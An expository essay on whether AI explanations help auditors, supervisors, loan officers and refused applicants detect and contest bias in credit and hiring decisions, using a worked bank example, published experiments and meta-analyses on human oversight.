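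None of the bank's explanations mentions any of this. Suppose it uses the two-input loan model, which approves only people who have both a steady job and savings. The model does not receive the applicant's sex, so an accurate feature attribution or counterfactual cannot name it. The 98 people the bank refused get these reasons:

| Applicant's record | Reason in the letter | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
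| Steady job and savings | None, as the bank approved the loan | 60 | 42 |
| Savings only | No steady job | 10 | 22 |
| Steady job only | No savings | 20 | 24 |
| Neither | No steady job and no savings | 10 | 12 |

Every letter matches the model's calculation, but nobody could tell from one letter that the bank refuses more women than men. When the auditor sorts the letters by sex, she can see where the gap arises. The bank refused 18 more women than men, and 12 of those extra refusals were solely for lack of a steady job. She checks the bank's definition of a steady job and finds that its software treats parental leave as a break in employment. Nine of the 22 women had returned to the same employer after leave. If the software counted their jobs correctly, the bank would approve 51 women, and the ratio would rise to 0.85.

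In this example, the outcome test revealed the problem, and the explanations helped the auditor find the cause faster. To combine them, the auditor had to know each applicant's sex. American lenders generally may not ask about sex or race except on mortgage applications, so auditors often have to estimate these from names and addresses.

The cause was also unusually easy to spot because people readily connect parental leave with women. Many proxies (inputs that stand in for a protected trait) are less obvious. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports an experiment in which explanations helped people recognise unfairness when the model used a protected trait directly, but not when it used a proxy.

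An auditor who insists on the most faithful explanation method may not detect bias any better. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested explanation methods on language models that detect hate speech. It measured how much weight each method's explanations gave to words that refer to a race, gender or religion, and whether this weight indicated how unfairly the model behaved. For race, the more faithful methods were not clearly better at detecting bias, and in some cases they were worse.

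The difference depended partly on how a method combines many numbers into one score for each word. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and an attribution method first calculates a contribution for each number. Averaging lets positive and negative contributions cancel, so +3 and −3 give 0. An L2 norm instead squares the contributions, adds them and takes the square root, which gives about 4.2. Averages sometimes scored better for faithfulness, but they were consistently much worse at identifying bias. An auditor therefore needs evidence that a method finds known biases, in addition to its faithfulness score.

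Equal approval rates may hide a stricter standard for one group. The economist Gary Becker therefore proposed comparing outcomes for people in each group who only just qualified. If 97% of the women who barely qualified repay their loans but only 90% of the men do, the bank probably held the women to a stricter standard. Auditors cannot run this check on refused applicants, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

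A bank can also choose a model to pass an outcome test, much as it can pick a convenient explanation. Many models may predict repayment about equally well, so the bank could train a hundred and keep one whose ratio happens to exceed 0.80 on the data the auditor will use. The auditor should calculate the ratio again on later applicants, whose data the bank could not have used to choose the model.

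### Whether a bias comes from the system or from society

After the bank corrects its treatment of parental leave, it still approves 60 men and only 51 women. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, argue that an auditor should ask whether such a gap originates in the system or reflects inequality outside it. They use a classification by Paola Lopez, a mathematician who also studies technology and society:

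| Type of bias | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The data misrepresent reality for reasons unrelated to structural inequality | Predicting employment after the pandemic from data collected before it |
| Socio-technical | Structural inequality makes the data misrepresent reality | Recording only two genders where the law recognises more |
| Societal | The data are accurate, but the reality they describe is unjust | Women's lower chances in the labour market |

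In the loan example, the error over parental leave is socio-technical. The nine women had steady jobs, but a rule that mostly affects women made the data about them wrong. The remaining gap is societal if it exists because women earn less and so save less. According to Fahimi and colleagues, a company can fix socio-technical bias within the system, and people can base legal claims on such bias. They hold that societal bias requires political action or a redistribution of resources.

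An auditor cannot make this distinction from an explanation alone. A woman whom the bank wrongly records as having no steady job gets the same SHAP values as a woman who really has none. The auditor has to compare the data with the facts, and can use the explanation only to decide which data to check first. Fahimi and colleagues accept that the diagnosis depends on who receives an explanation, what resources they have and what current methods can do, and that the line between the types is not always clear.

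A bank could use societal bias as an excuse. But EU law can treat even an accurate criterion as indirect discrimination if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage and the bank cannot justify using it. The bank can also act without waiting for society to change, for example by accepting a long record of paid rent in place of savings.

How an organisation uses a prediction matters as much as whether it is accurate. Austria's public employment service designed an algorithm that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work and explicitly lowered the estimate for women, people with care responsibilities and people with non-European citizenship. People with a chance between 25% and 66% were to get support. Officials expected those above that range to find work alone and those below it not to find work even with support. A woman whose estimate fell from 30% to 20% because of her sex would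 therefore have lost support, while a woman whose estimate fell from 70% to 60% would have gained it. An explanation of the estimate would list sex as a negative factor in both cases. Lopez argues that the same predictions could be used to diagnose inequality. The service could, for instance, have given the most help to the people with the lowest chances.

### Finding the fault in one decision

If women had been approved at the same rate as men, 18 more of them would have got loans. The ratio of 0.70 does not show which women those would have been.

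For one of the nine women who had taken leave, the auditor starts with the decision record. According to the explanation, the bank refused her because she lacked a steady job. Her payslips show the same employer before and after a ten-month gap. The auditor corrects the entry and reruns the model, and her score rises from 0.3 to 0.9, above the threshold of 0.6. The explanation, the payslips and the rerun together show that the error caused the refusal. The explanation alone would only have shown which input counted against her.

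The auditor can then search the records for everyone with a similar gap, so one complaint can expose a fault that affects many people, even if they are too few to change the approval ratio much. If the error had affected one woman in a thousand, the outcome test would not have detected it.

A model can be wrong about an applicant even when the data are correct and the bank follows an approved rule. Suppose a bank refuses loans to everyone its model classes as a bad risk, and 95% of them would have defaulted while the other 5% would have repaid. An explanation can show someone in that 5% how the model reached its prediction, but it cannot show that the prediction was wrong, and after a refusal nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. The auditor can only judge the system as a whole, by deciding whether the bank should accept a 5% error rate among the people it refuses.

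### How much access an auditor needs

An auditor's access limits what she can do. The table lists the main levels of access, each of which normally includes those above it.

| Access | What it adds | What she still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, from past decisions or her own queries | Approval rates by group; the effect of changing one input | Why the model behaves as it does |
| The company's explanations | Leads, and fewer queries if the company is honest | Whether the company chose or invented a convenient account |
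| The model's internals and training data | Explanations she computes herself; the source of a learned proxy | What employees knew, and what they did with the outputs |
| Documents and staff | The purpose of the system, rejected alternatives, overrides and earlier warnings | How the system behaves in situations nobody has tested |

*XAudit* gives a formal reason why queries are not always enough. An auditor can use them to establish a property only if any two models with identical outputs must share it. Suppose two banks have models that behave identically, but engineers at one included neighbourhood as an input by oversight, while managers at the other included it to keep out people from certain districts. An auditor could not tell the banks apart with any number of queries, but might do so by reading their emails and interviewing the engineers.

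Documents cannot replace tests either. A policy that forbids using a person's neighbourhood is evidence of what managers intended, but the model may have learned to infer the neighbourhood from shopping patterns anyway. If an auditor sees only documents and explanations, all of the evidence comes from the company under audit.

Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, because an efficient audit reveals part of the model. The auditor used the nearest counterfactual to settle the neighbourhood question in one query, but she also learned the ratio of the model's two weights, 3 to 4. *XAudit* suggests that cryptographic proofs might keep the model secret, though a duty of confidentiality for the auditor would be simpler.

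Outside evaluators of AI models depend on agreements with the companies they examine. Under such agreements, the nonprofit METR and the safety lab Apollo Research have both tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

A company that grants access by agreement can decide whom to admit and how much to show. Examiners whom a regulator stations inside a bank are in a stronger position because the bank cannot choose them or negotiate what they may look at.

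An agreement could also let the company redact the report or delay its publication. In a lending audit, redacting a scoring model's code need not weaken a finding that the model disadvantages women. A delay could do more harm if the report came out after the deadline for refused applicants to complain. An audit contract should therefore cap any delay and require the published report to mark each redaction, so that readers know what kind of material is missing.

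### What financial supervisors accept when they cannot read a model

Financial supervisors have more practice in reviewing models than almost any other authority, because banks have long used models to set prices, grant loans and calculate how much capital they need. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people with enough influence to bring about changes. Banks were to check that a model's design was sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what later happened.

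That guidance already dealt with models that a bank could not inspect, such as products whose suppliers kept the code secret. It told the bank to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and observing the output) and on comparisons with other models. Supervisors accepted these tests of behaviour where they could not get an account of the inner workings, but they still expected the bank to understand what the product could and could not do.

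Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions takes a similar approach to AI in its *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The regulator expects banks and insurers to keep an inventory of their models, rate each one's risk, and review the riskier ones more thoroughly throughout their use. A chatbot that gives opening hours therefore needs much less scrutiny than a model that rejects mortgage applications, even if both are equally hard to explain.

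*Managing explanations* (2025), by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, warns that current methods for explaining AI models can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. It suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the risks with adequate safeguards. For models that determine a bank's capital, supervisors could restrict complex AI to certain types of exposure or set an output floor.

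An output floor limits the damage a faulty model can do, even if nobody understands the model. The international Basel rules already set one for banks' internal models, at 72.5% of the result from a standard formula. In simplified terms, if the formula gives a capital requirement of €100 million and the bank's own model gives only €60 million, the bank must hold €72.5 million.

Such safeguards suit a supervisor whose main concern is that the bank stays solvent, but they do much less for an applicant whom the bank refuses. A bank with ample capital could still refuse her because of an error about her job, and a model that predicts losses accurately across 100,000 loans may do so partly by treating one group unfairly. Lending law also entitles her to reasons, whatever the banking supervisor accepts. A model may therefore be acceptable for calculating capital but not for deciding on individual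 loans.

Supervisors can learn things from explanations that a single applicant cannot. Bauer and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern one person's score, from global ones, which describe a model's average behaviour across many cases. They consider global explanations particularly valuable to banking supervisors, who can use them to detect unexpected patterns that may indicate discrimination.

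Averages can also hide the pattern a supervisor is looking for. Suppose part-time work lowers the scores of 50 women by 0.2 and raises the scores of 50 men by 0.2, because the model treats the men as students with good prospects. The average effect is zero, so a global explanation that reports averages would make part-time work seem irrelevant. The supervisor should ask for results by group and for the spread of effects as well as their average.

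Bauer and colleagues also suggest that a trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring companies should produce explanations, because the companies have a conflict of interest. They describe explanations as a public good. Lenders have a reason to say little, since they know that what they tell one customer is unlikely to stay confidential for long. Secrecy can also protect a scoring company from competition, since neither customers nor rivals can judge how good its scores are.

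An intermediary with access to the model, similar to the trusted third party in *XAudit*, could choose the explanation method and the comparison group and use the same ones for every lender. Lenders could then no longer pick a convenient explanation, but the intermediary would still have to confirm that the model it received is the one the lender uses. Its independence would depend on who pays it. A fee from each scoring company could recreate the conflict of interest, while a public levy on all of them would make it harder for any one company to pressure the intermediary.

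### Explanations in enforcement

Two American cases show how regulators weigh explanations against other evidence. In November 2019, customers complained that Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, had given women much lower credit limits than their husbands, although the couples shared their finances. Customer service staff could not give them a satisfactory reason, which made them more suspicious. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state.

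In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department found no unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. The bank could identify the factors behind the decisions that customers had complained about, such as credit scores, debts and income, which can differ between spouses. These explanations mattered in the individual complaints, but the department could not have cleared the bank of discriminating against women in general without data on the other applicants.

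Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025. The attorney general alleged that the company had failed to test its AI lending model adequately for unequal effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. One input was the average default rate of the college an applicant had attended, an accurate statistic about the college that can penalise an applicant for other students' defaults. The attorney general also alleged that the company had sent rejected applicants faulty notices of the reasons for their rejection. The faulty notices were a separate violation from any discrimination by the model, so a lender with fair outcomes could still have faced that part of the case.

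## Whether explanations improve human oversight

Auditors and regulators usually examine a loan refusal after the applicant has received it. A loan officer sees the system's recommendation earlier, so an explanation that helps her notice a mistake can prevent a wrongful refusal. EU law relies on people in her position. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, AI Act Service Desk). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly with the tools available, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. This duty applies to hiring and credit systems from 2 December 2027.

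Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. This is a modest demand, since an officer can know about the bias and still give in to it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how many files the officer must clear each day.

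### How to measure good oversight

An overseer over-relies on a system when she accepts a wrong output, and under-relies on it when she rejects a correct one. Good oversight means avoiding both errors, so an experiment has to count both. Suppose an officer reviews 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct, first without explanations and then with them. Each decision is yes or no, so rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right decision.

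| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| All recommendations accepted | 78 | 92 |
| Right decisions | 82 | 84 |

With explanations, the officer makes more correct decisions because she agrees more often with a system that is usually right. But she catches only 6 of the system's 20 mistakes, down from 12. A bank could still cite her higher accuracy to report that the explanations had improved her work.

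Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance on AI. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, found that some studies define it as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Others ask whether people say they trust the AI more when it is right, or whether they bet on whichever of the human and the AI would do better on a future task. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is about what overseers do, so trust ratings are weak evidence that overseers can fulfil it.

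### The pooled evidence

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. The meta-analyses below use Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. If officers' accuracy typically varies from the average by 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means the groups' averages differ by 5 points.

The main benchmark is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did much better than people alone, but on average worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference.

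*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) isolated the effect of explanations by comparing people who received AI advice with an explanation to people who received only the advice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 benchmark to check whether participants had learned the correct answer after each case.

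| Analysis | Comparison | Data | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI against people alone | 370 results | +0.64 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI against the better of the two alone | 370 results | −0.23 |
| Haag | AI with explanations against no AI | 4,589 participants | +0.52 |
| Haag | AI with explanations against AI without them | 7,706 participants | +0.09 |
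| Berger and colleagues | People with AI, explanations and feedback against the better of the two alone | 24 results | +0.30 |
| Berger and colleagues | People with AI and explanations but no feedback against the better of the two alone | 148 results | −0.31 |

Haag's figure of 0.09 is the most direct answer to the question. With a spread of 10 points, it means that explanations raise accuracy by just under one percentage point. Even that may be an overestimate, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it could have been due to chance. The effects of feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly. Haag measured only accuracy, so over-reliance like the officer's could have risen despite the small gain.

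Whether the person or the AI is better at the task also matters. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination outperformed both partners when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one experiment they describe, which used the same design for several tasks, people alone were right 55% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

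This is awkward for Article 14, since banks often buy a model because it predicts defaults better than their officers do. But the article aims to protect people's rights as well as average accuracy, so a bank could reasonably accept slightly less accurate lending if its officers caught the mistakes that violate someone's rights.

The result on feedback is the most hopeful but the least certain. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave participants any feedback on outcomes, and the gain of 0.30 is not clearly different from zero. None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the gain. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that would settle it. Practice may not be enough either. Researchers report in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* that people in an experiment did not learn to disregard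 poor advice over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory system

Most participants in such experiments are not professionals in the field they are judging. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Most of the team came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

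The applicants were also real people, 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

One group of professionals decided alone, a second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The advice came with an explanation, produced using LIME, that graded each of an applicant's traits with plus and minus signs. The generic AI might give a man two pluses for his gender and a woman two minuses. The researchers also warned the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

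The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, partly because people overrode it in favour of the applicants they preferred.

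Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This weak influence was still enough to change the direction of the bias across hundreds of people. The influence would be hard to notice in the work of any one officer, who would often seem to be overriding the system.

The experiment cannot show whether the grades helped or did harm, since no group received the recommendations without them. It does show that professionals may still act on advice when the explanation openly displays a bias next to an explicit warning. Similarly, participants in a University of Washington hiring experiment chose candidates in line with a simulated AI's biased suggestions, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

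### Accurate information that misleads

The grades in the Joint Research Centre's experiment at least showed what the AI was doing. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested explanations that contain only true statements but omit the one that matters. The paper borrows the term "trust junk" from earlier work to describe information that makes a model look trustworthy without helping anyone assess it.

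Researchers built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers. The model predicts that all Black men will fail and everyone else will pass. The study's 83 participants did not know this rule. Each reviewed eight candidates along with the model's predictions, and judged whether each candidate would pass.

| Group | What participants saw | Participants |
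|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The candidate's profile, the prediction, and who built the model | 28 |
| Model | The same, plus statistics on the model's accuracy | 27 |
| Everything | The same, plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of three similar candidates | 28 |

All the added information was correct. The model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time, and participants did not have this figure for comparison. The charts covered grades and test scores, which suggested that the model used them. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions. Most Black men in the data had passed, so these profiles helped to hide that the model predicted all of them would fail.

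Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also had a higher rate of over-reliance (89.3% against 75.3%) and were more satisfied with the explanation. In the baseline group, 12 of the 28 participants raised a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either group that saw more. Of all 83 participants, only three partly identified what drove the predictions, and none worked out the rule.

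The experiment was small, and its participants were not exam officials. It tests a defence a company might offer, that every statement in its explanation is true. A regulator who checked each item on that screen would have found nothing false, so she would have to ask instead whether an overseer could use the screen to find the model's worst fault. The experiment is not evidence against honest feature attributions, because the researchers deliberately withheld any figure showing how much race and gender mattered.

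Fluent prose may have a similar effect. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment by researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington, in which evaluators screened proposals with a language model's help. When the model recommended passing or rejecting a proposal without giving a rationale, the evaluators' decisions moved closer to those of four experts. Adding a written rationale did not bring them any closer.

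### When the explanation does name the bias

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* studies explanations that truthfully show what the model used, a case "Trust Junk" leaves out. Its 350 participants judged whether people would repay small loans on time. The loans came from a real lending website, but the researchers added either a gender or a university to each applicant. The university could reveal gender because some were women's colleges. The researchers trained the model to be biased. In each set of ten applicants, it predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time, so the women's rate was 0.67 times the men's.

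Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a bar for each input showing how far it had pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late". After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone in the direct-bias groups that the model had failed the four-fifths test. They gave the proxy groups the same warning, and also told some of them which universities were associated with women.

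| What participants received | Model used gender directly | Model used the university as a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone, compared with none | Noticed unfairness more; decided less equally | No change in noticing; decided less equally |
| Disclosure added to explanations | No significant change in either | With full disclosure, noticed more and decided more equally |
| Explanations and disclosure, compared with neither | Noticed more; no significant change in equality | Noticed more; no significant change in equality |

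The top row is the most troubling for Article 14. When the bars showed that being a woman counted against an applicant, participants were more likely to call the model unfair, but they predicted on-time repayment for fewer women than participants without explanations did. The researchers suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a biased prediction instead of challenging it. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

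Explanations also made participants more accurate, but that gain is hard to interpret. To imitate biased historical data, the researchers had assigned genders so that women repaid on time less often, which meant participants could score better by rating women lower. A bank that judged its officers against its own past records could likewise mistake bias for accuracy.

Human oversight still helped, because people working with the model made more equal decisions than the model alone would have, with or without explanations. Explanations reduced that benefit, and telling people about the proxy restored some of it. A bank that knows its model disadvantages women should therefore say so on the officer's screen, although fixing the model would be better.

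### When explanations have helped

Explanations have clearly helped people in some experiments but not in others. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed two earlier studies to find out why explanations had worked in one and not the other. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, and the effect of explanations ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points.

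How much an explanation can improve a person's decisions depends on how well they already decide without it. A perfect reasoner could work out everything in an explanation computed from an applicant's file and the model's prediction, so the explanation can help only someone who has missed something in the file. Suppose a loan officer making the best possible use of 100 applicants' files would decide 85 cases correctly. Explanations can add at most 5 correct decisions if she already gets 80 right without them, but up to 20 if she gets only 65 right.

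Most people can tell a happy review from an angry one, so they had little to gain from explanations. With the fake reviews, people without explanations achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing. Before buying an explanation tool, a bank could make the same comparison by testing its officers without one.

In the reanalysis, highlighting words at random also raised accuracy in the fake review task by 7 points. The bank should therefore be cautious, because some of the benefit may have come from people looking harder at the text rather than from information about the model.

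Explanations also seem more useful when people can check the answer with little effort. *The Impact of Explanations* cites an experiment in which explanations helped people answer trivia questions, where a good clue may be easy to recognise. In the loan case, an officer can compare "no steady job" with the payslips in a minute and catch the error over parental leave. If the explanation is instead a SHAP value of −0.16 for savings, she can look up only the savings themselves.

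Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the recommendation. Guo and colleagues disagree, because information can help people decide when to rely on their own knowledge even if it doesn't let them verify the recommendation. For example, a note that the model is often wrong about self-employed applicants gives the officer a reason to read the accounts herself, even though it doesn't show whether the model is wrong about this applicant. Both views favour explanations that lead her to check other evidence, which the crowded screen in the bar exam experiment did not do.

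Expertise can help too. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts made predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who had first received an explanation of the AI's general logic judged their own abilities more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. But deciding which tasks to give to a machine is a different skill from catching its mistakes afterwards. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had relevant experience but still followed a biased system.

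Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer, for instance by having them decide first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites several experiments on it. In one, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that it can reduce over-reliance, and another reduced over-reliance by showing only part of an explanation. The benefit comes from how people use the explanation, so a bank could not get it just by buying a more faithful explanation method.

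### Whether the experiments were a fair test

Hullman and colleagues argue that participants in these experiments can be blamed for poor decisions only if they had enough information to make better ones. Participants need to know what they are choosing between, how the researchers will score their choices, and how the information on the screen relates to the truth, for instance how often the AI is right. Of 39 recent studies that found fault with people's decisions, only 10 gave participants this information in even one of their conditions.

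The loan officer's case shows why the objection is strong. Suppose that 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong and she has no information that would help her tell which. Her best policy is to accept them all, which makes her right 80 times, but a researcher would record that she over-relied on all 20 wrong recommendations. If she tried to be more critical and rejected 20 at random, she would on average reject 16 correct recommendations and 4 wrong ones, and would be right only 68 times.

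"Trust Junk" is open to this criticism. Participants did not know how many candidates usually pass, so they could not tell that 93.7% was a poor result, and eight predictions gave them little chance to discover the rule. It would be unfair to call them careless. But these limits do not explain why the group that saw more information agreed with the model more. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the added information probably caused the difference, regardless of how a perfect reasoner would have responded.

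The pooled average effect of 0.09 may also understate what explanations could do in a better-designed task, if many of the experiments gave people no way to recognise a mistake. But that would not mean explanations work in the tasks banks give their staff, and a bank that claims they do should have to provide evidence.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment did set a clear goal, which may be part of the problem. Participants earned money for picking applicants who performed well but nothing for being fair, and most would have earned more by following the AI every time, even when it was the discriminatory one. They relied on the biased AI too little to maximize their pay, but too much by the standard of discrimination law. Article 14 does not specify which of these mistakes matters more, so an employer who tells staff to oversee a system has to specify it.

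### Staff with caseloads and targets

Real officers may catch more of a model's mistakes than study participants do, because they know their field and may be able to telephone an applicant. They may also catch fewer, because they have many more files and a manager who counts them. Suppose an officer handles 60 files in a 450-minute working day, the model is wrong about 5% of them, and checking an explanation against the applicant's documents takes five minutes. Checking all 60 would take 300 of her 450 minutes and find at most three mistakes.

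The reviewer will probably skim, which is understandable. The bank could instead direct her to the files where the model is least reliable, such as those with gaps in employment. If 12 files a day have such gaps and contain two of the three mistakes, she can check them properly in an hour. To do this, the bank needs to know where its model fails, which it can learn from audits and past corrections.

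Incentives can prevent even a good explanation from improving oversight. If an officer has to write a paragraph to override the system but only click a button to agree, a busy officer will find it easier to agree. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing on data protection, describes it as a common mistake to assume that operators have the authority to decide and a suitable way to override the system.

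Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using high-risk systems must ensure that overseers are competent. Competent overseers also need enough time to review cases, so a supervisor who inspects a bank should ask for its caseloads and override rates as well as its training certificates. A very low override rate may mean that overseers are rubber-stamping decisions or that the model is good, so the supervisor also needs to know how many of the model's mistakes the overseers missed.

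A bank can test whether explanations improve oversight by secretly mixing past files, some sound and some with known faults, into its officers' daily work and showing explanations to a randomly chosen half of the officers. It should count the faults each group catches and the sound recommendations each group rejects. If officers with explanations catch 18 of 40 faults and those without catch 24, the explanations are probably not helping, even if the officers like them. The faulty files should be about as rare as real mistakes, or officers will become unusually watchful during the test.

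Planted loan files with known errors could also give officers prompt feedback. An officer who approves a loan may wait years to learn whether it was a mistake, and she never learns whether a refusal was. With a planted file, the bank can tell her the same day that the income was wrong and that the explanation had pointed to it.

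## Whether explanations help people contest decisions

A refused applicant can sometimes catch a mistake that the loan officer missed, because she knows her own history. For example, the nine women whose parental leave the bank's software treated as a break in employment knew that they had returned to the same employer. To get a refusal overturned, an applicant needs to find out what data the bank used, what rule it applied and why it refused her. She also needs someone to appeal to and a remedy if she is right.

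A loan applicant with savings should score 0.9, but the bank's model, which uses only her job and her savings, scores her 0.3. The bank could send her a SHAP chart showing that her job contributed −0.26 to the score and her savings contributed +0.09. Or it could send a counterfactual explanation, telling her that she would have got the loan with a steady job.

| What she needs | In her case | SHAP chart | Counterfactual |
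|---|---|---|---|
| The data used | "No steady job" | Yes, if it prints the recorded values | Only for the inputs it proposes to change |
| The rule or standard | Leave counts as a break; the threshold is 0.6 | No | One combination that would pass |
| The grounds | The bank refused her for lack of a steady job | Which inputs lowered her score | One change that would have been enough |
| Someone to appeal to | A reviewer at the bank, then an ombudsman or a court | No | No |
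| A remedy | A corrected record and a new decision | No | No, only a way to qualify next time |

Either explanation would alert her to the error, because both mention her job. A counterfactual about another input, such as the size of the loan, would not reveal it.

She might also challenge the rule itself, arguing that counting leave as a break puts women at a disadvantage. For that she needs figures on how the bank treats other people, which an explanation of her own case does not contain. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* proposes giving applicants two kinds of counterfactual. One names a change within their control that would have brought approval, and the other confirms that changing an irrelevant trait, such as sex, would not have. Many refused applicants want to know the second, but it would mislead this one. The model never receives her sex, so the bank could truthfully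 tell her that it would have refused a man with the same entries, even if the rule puts women at a disadvantage.

Huang and Grote suggest letting the applicant ask the model as many questions as she likes. She could ask what would have happened without the gap in her employment, and the answer would be good evidence for her complaint. This gives her some of the bank's power to choose which counterfactual she sees, and she can draw on facts about her life that the bank does not have. Huang and Grote concede that she still has to know what evidence to look for. If she does not suspect that the employment gap mattered, she may ask about something else, such as her savings.

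### How legal experts judged explanations of a refused loan

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in data protection law whether common explanation methods would help a bank customer who had been refused credit. Nine of the roughly thirty people approached completed a questionnaire, and six interviews followed. The experts acted as the bank's legal consultant. A black-box model trained on German credit data made the decisions and was right about 81.5% of the time.

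Every expert saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decision. The three were a SHAP chart for the customer, counterfactuals from DiCE, and a pair of rules from a method called LORE. One LORE rule explains the refusal, and the other describes a case that would have succeeded.

| Explanation | Experts who assessed it | Enough for the customer to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
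|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | No | No |
| SHAP, this customer | 8 | Evenly split | Clearly not |
| DiCE counterfactuals | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE rules | 4 | Half said no, half were unsure | Opinions varied |

The last two columns differ because a customer can object to a decision without being able to say which law the bank broke. One expert thought the SHAP chart would at least show customers where to inquire further, and that "they can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". Another thought counterfactuals would please a customer who could improve her finances and reapply, but the expert could not see how they would help her assess the risk of discrimination.

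The experts gave much the same answers whether the model had wrongly classed a customer as high risk or had been right. In both cases, they wanted to know how the model worked. These explanations therefore give no special help to customers who would have repaid, though those customers have the most reason to complain.

The experts saw no conflict of interest between the bank and its customer in the questionnaire, but they were divided in the interviews. State and colleagues assumed a bank that explained itself voluntarily and truthfully, so these findings do little to address the warning from Bordt and colleagues about banks that choose convenient explanations.

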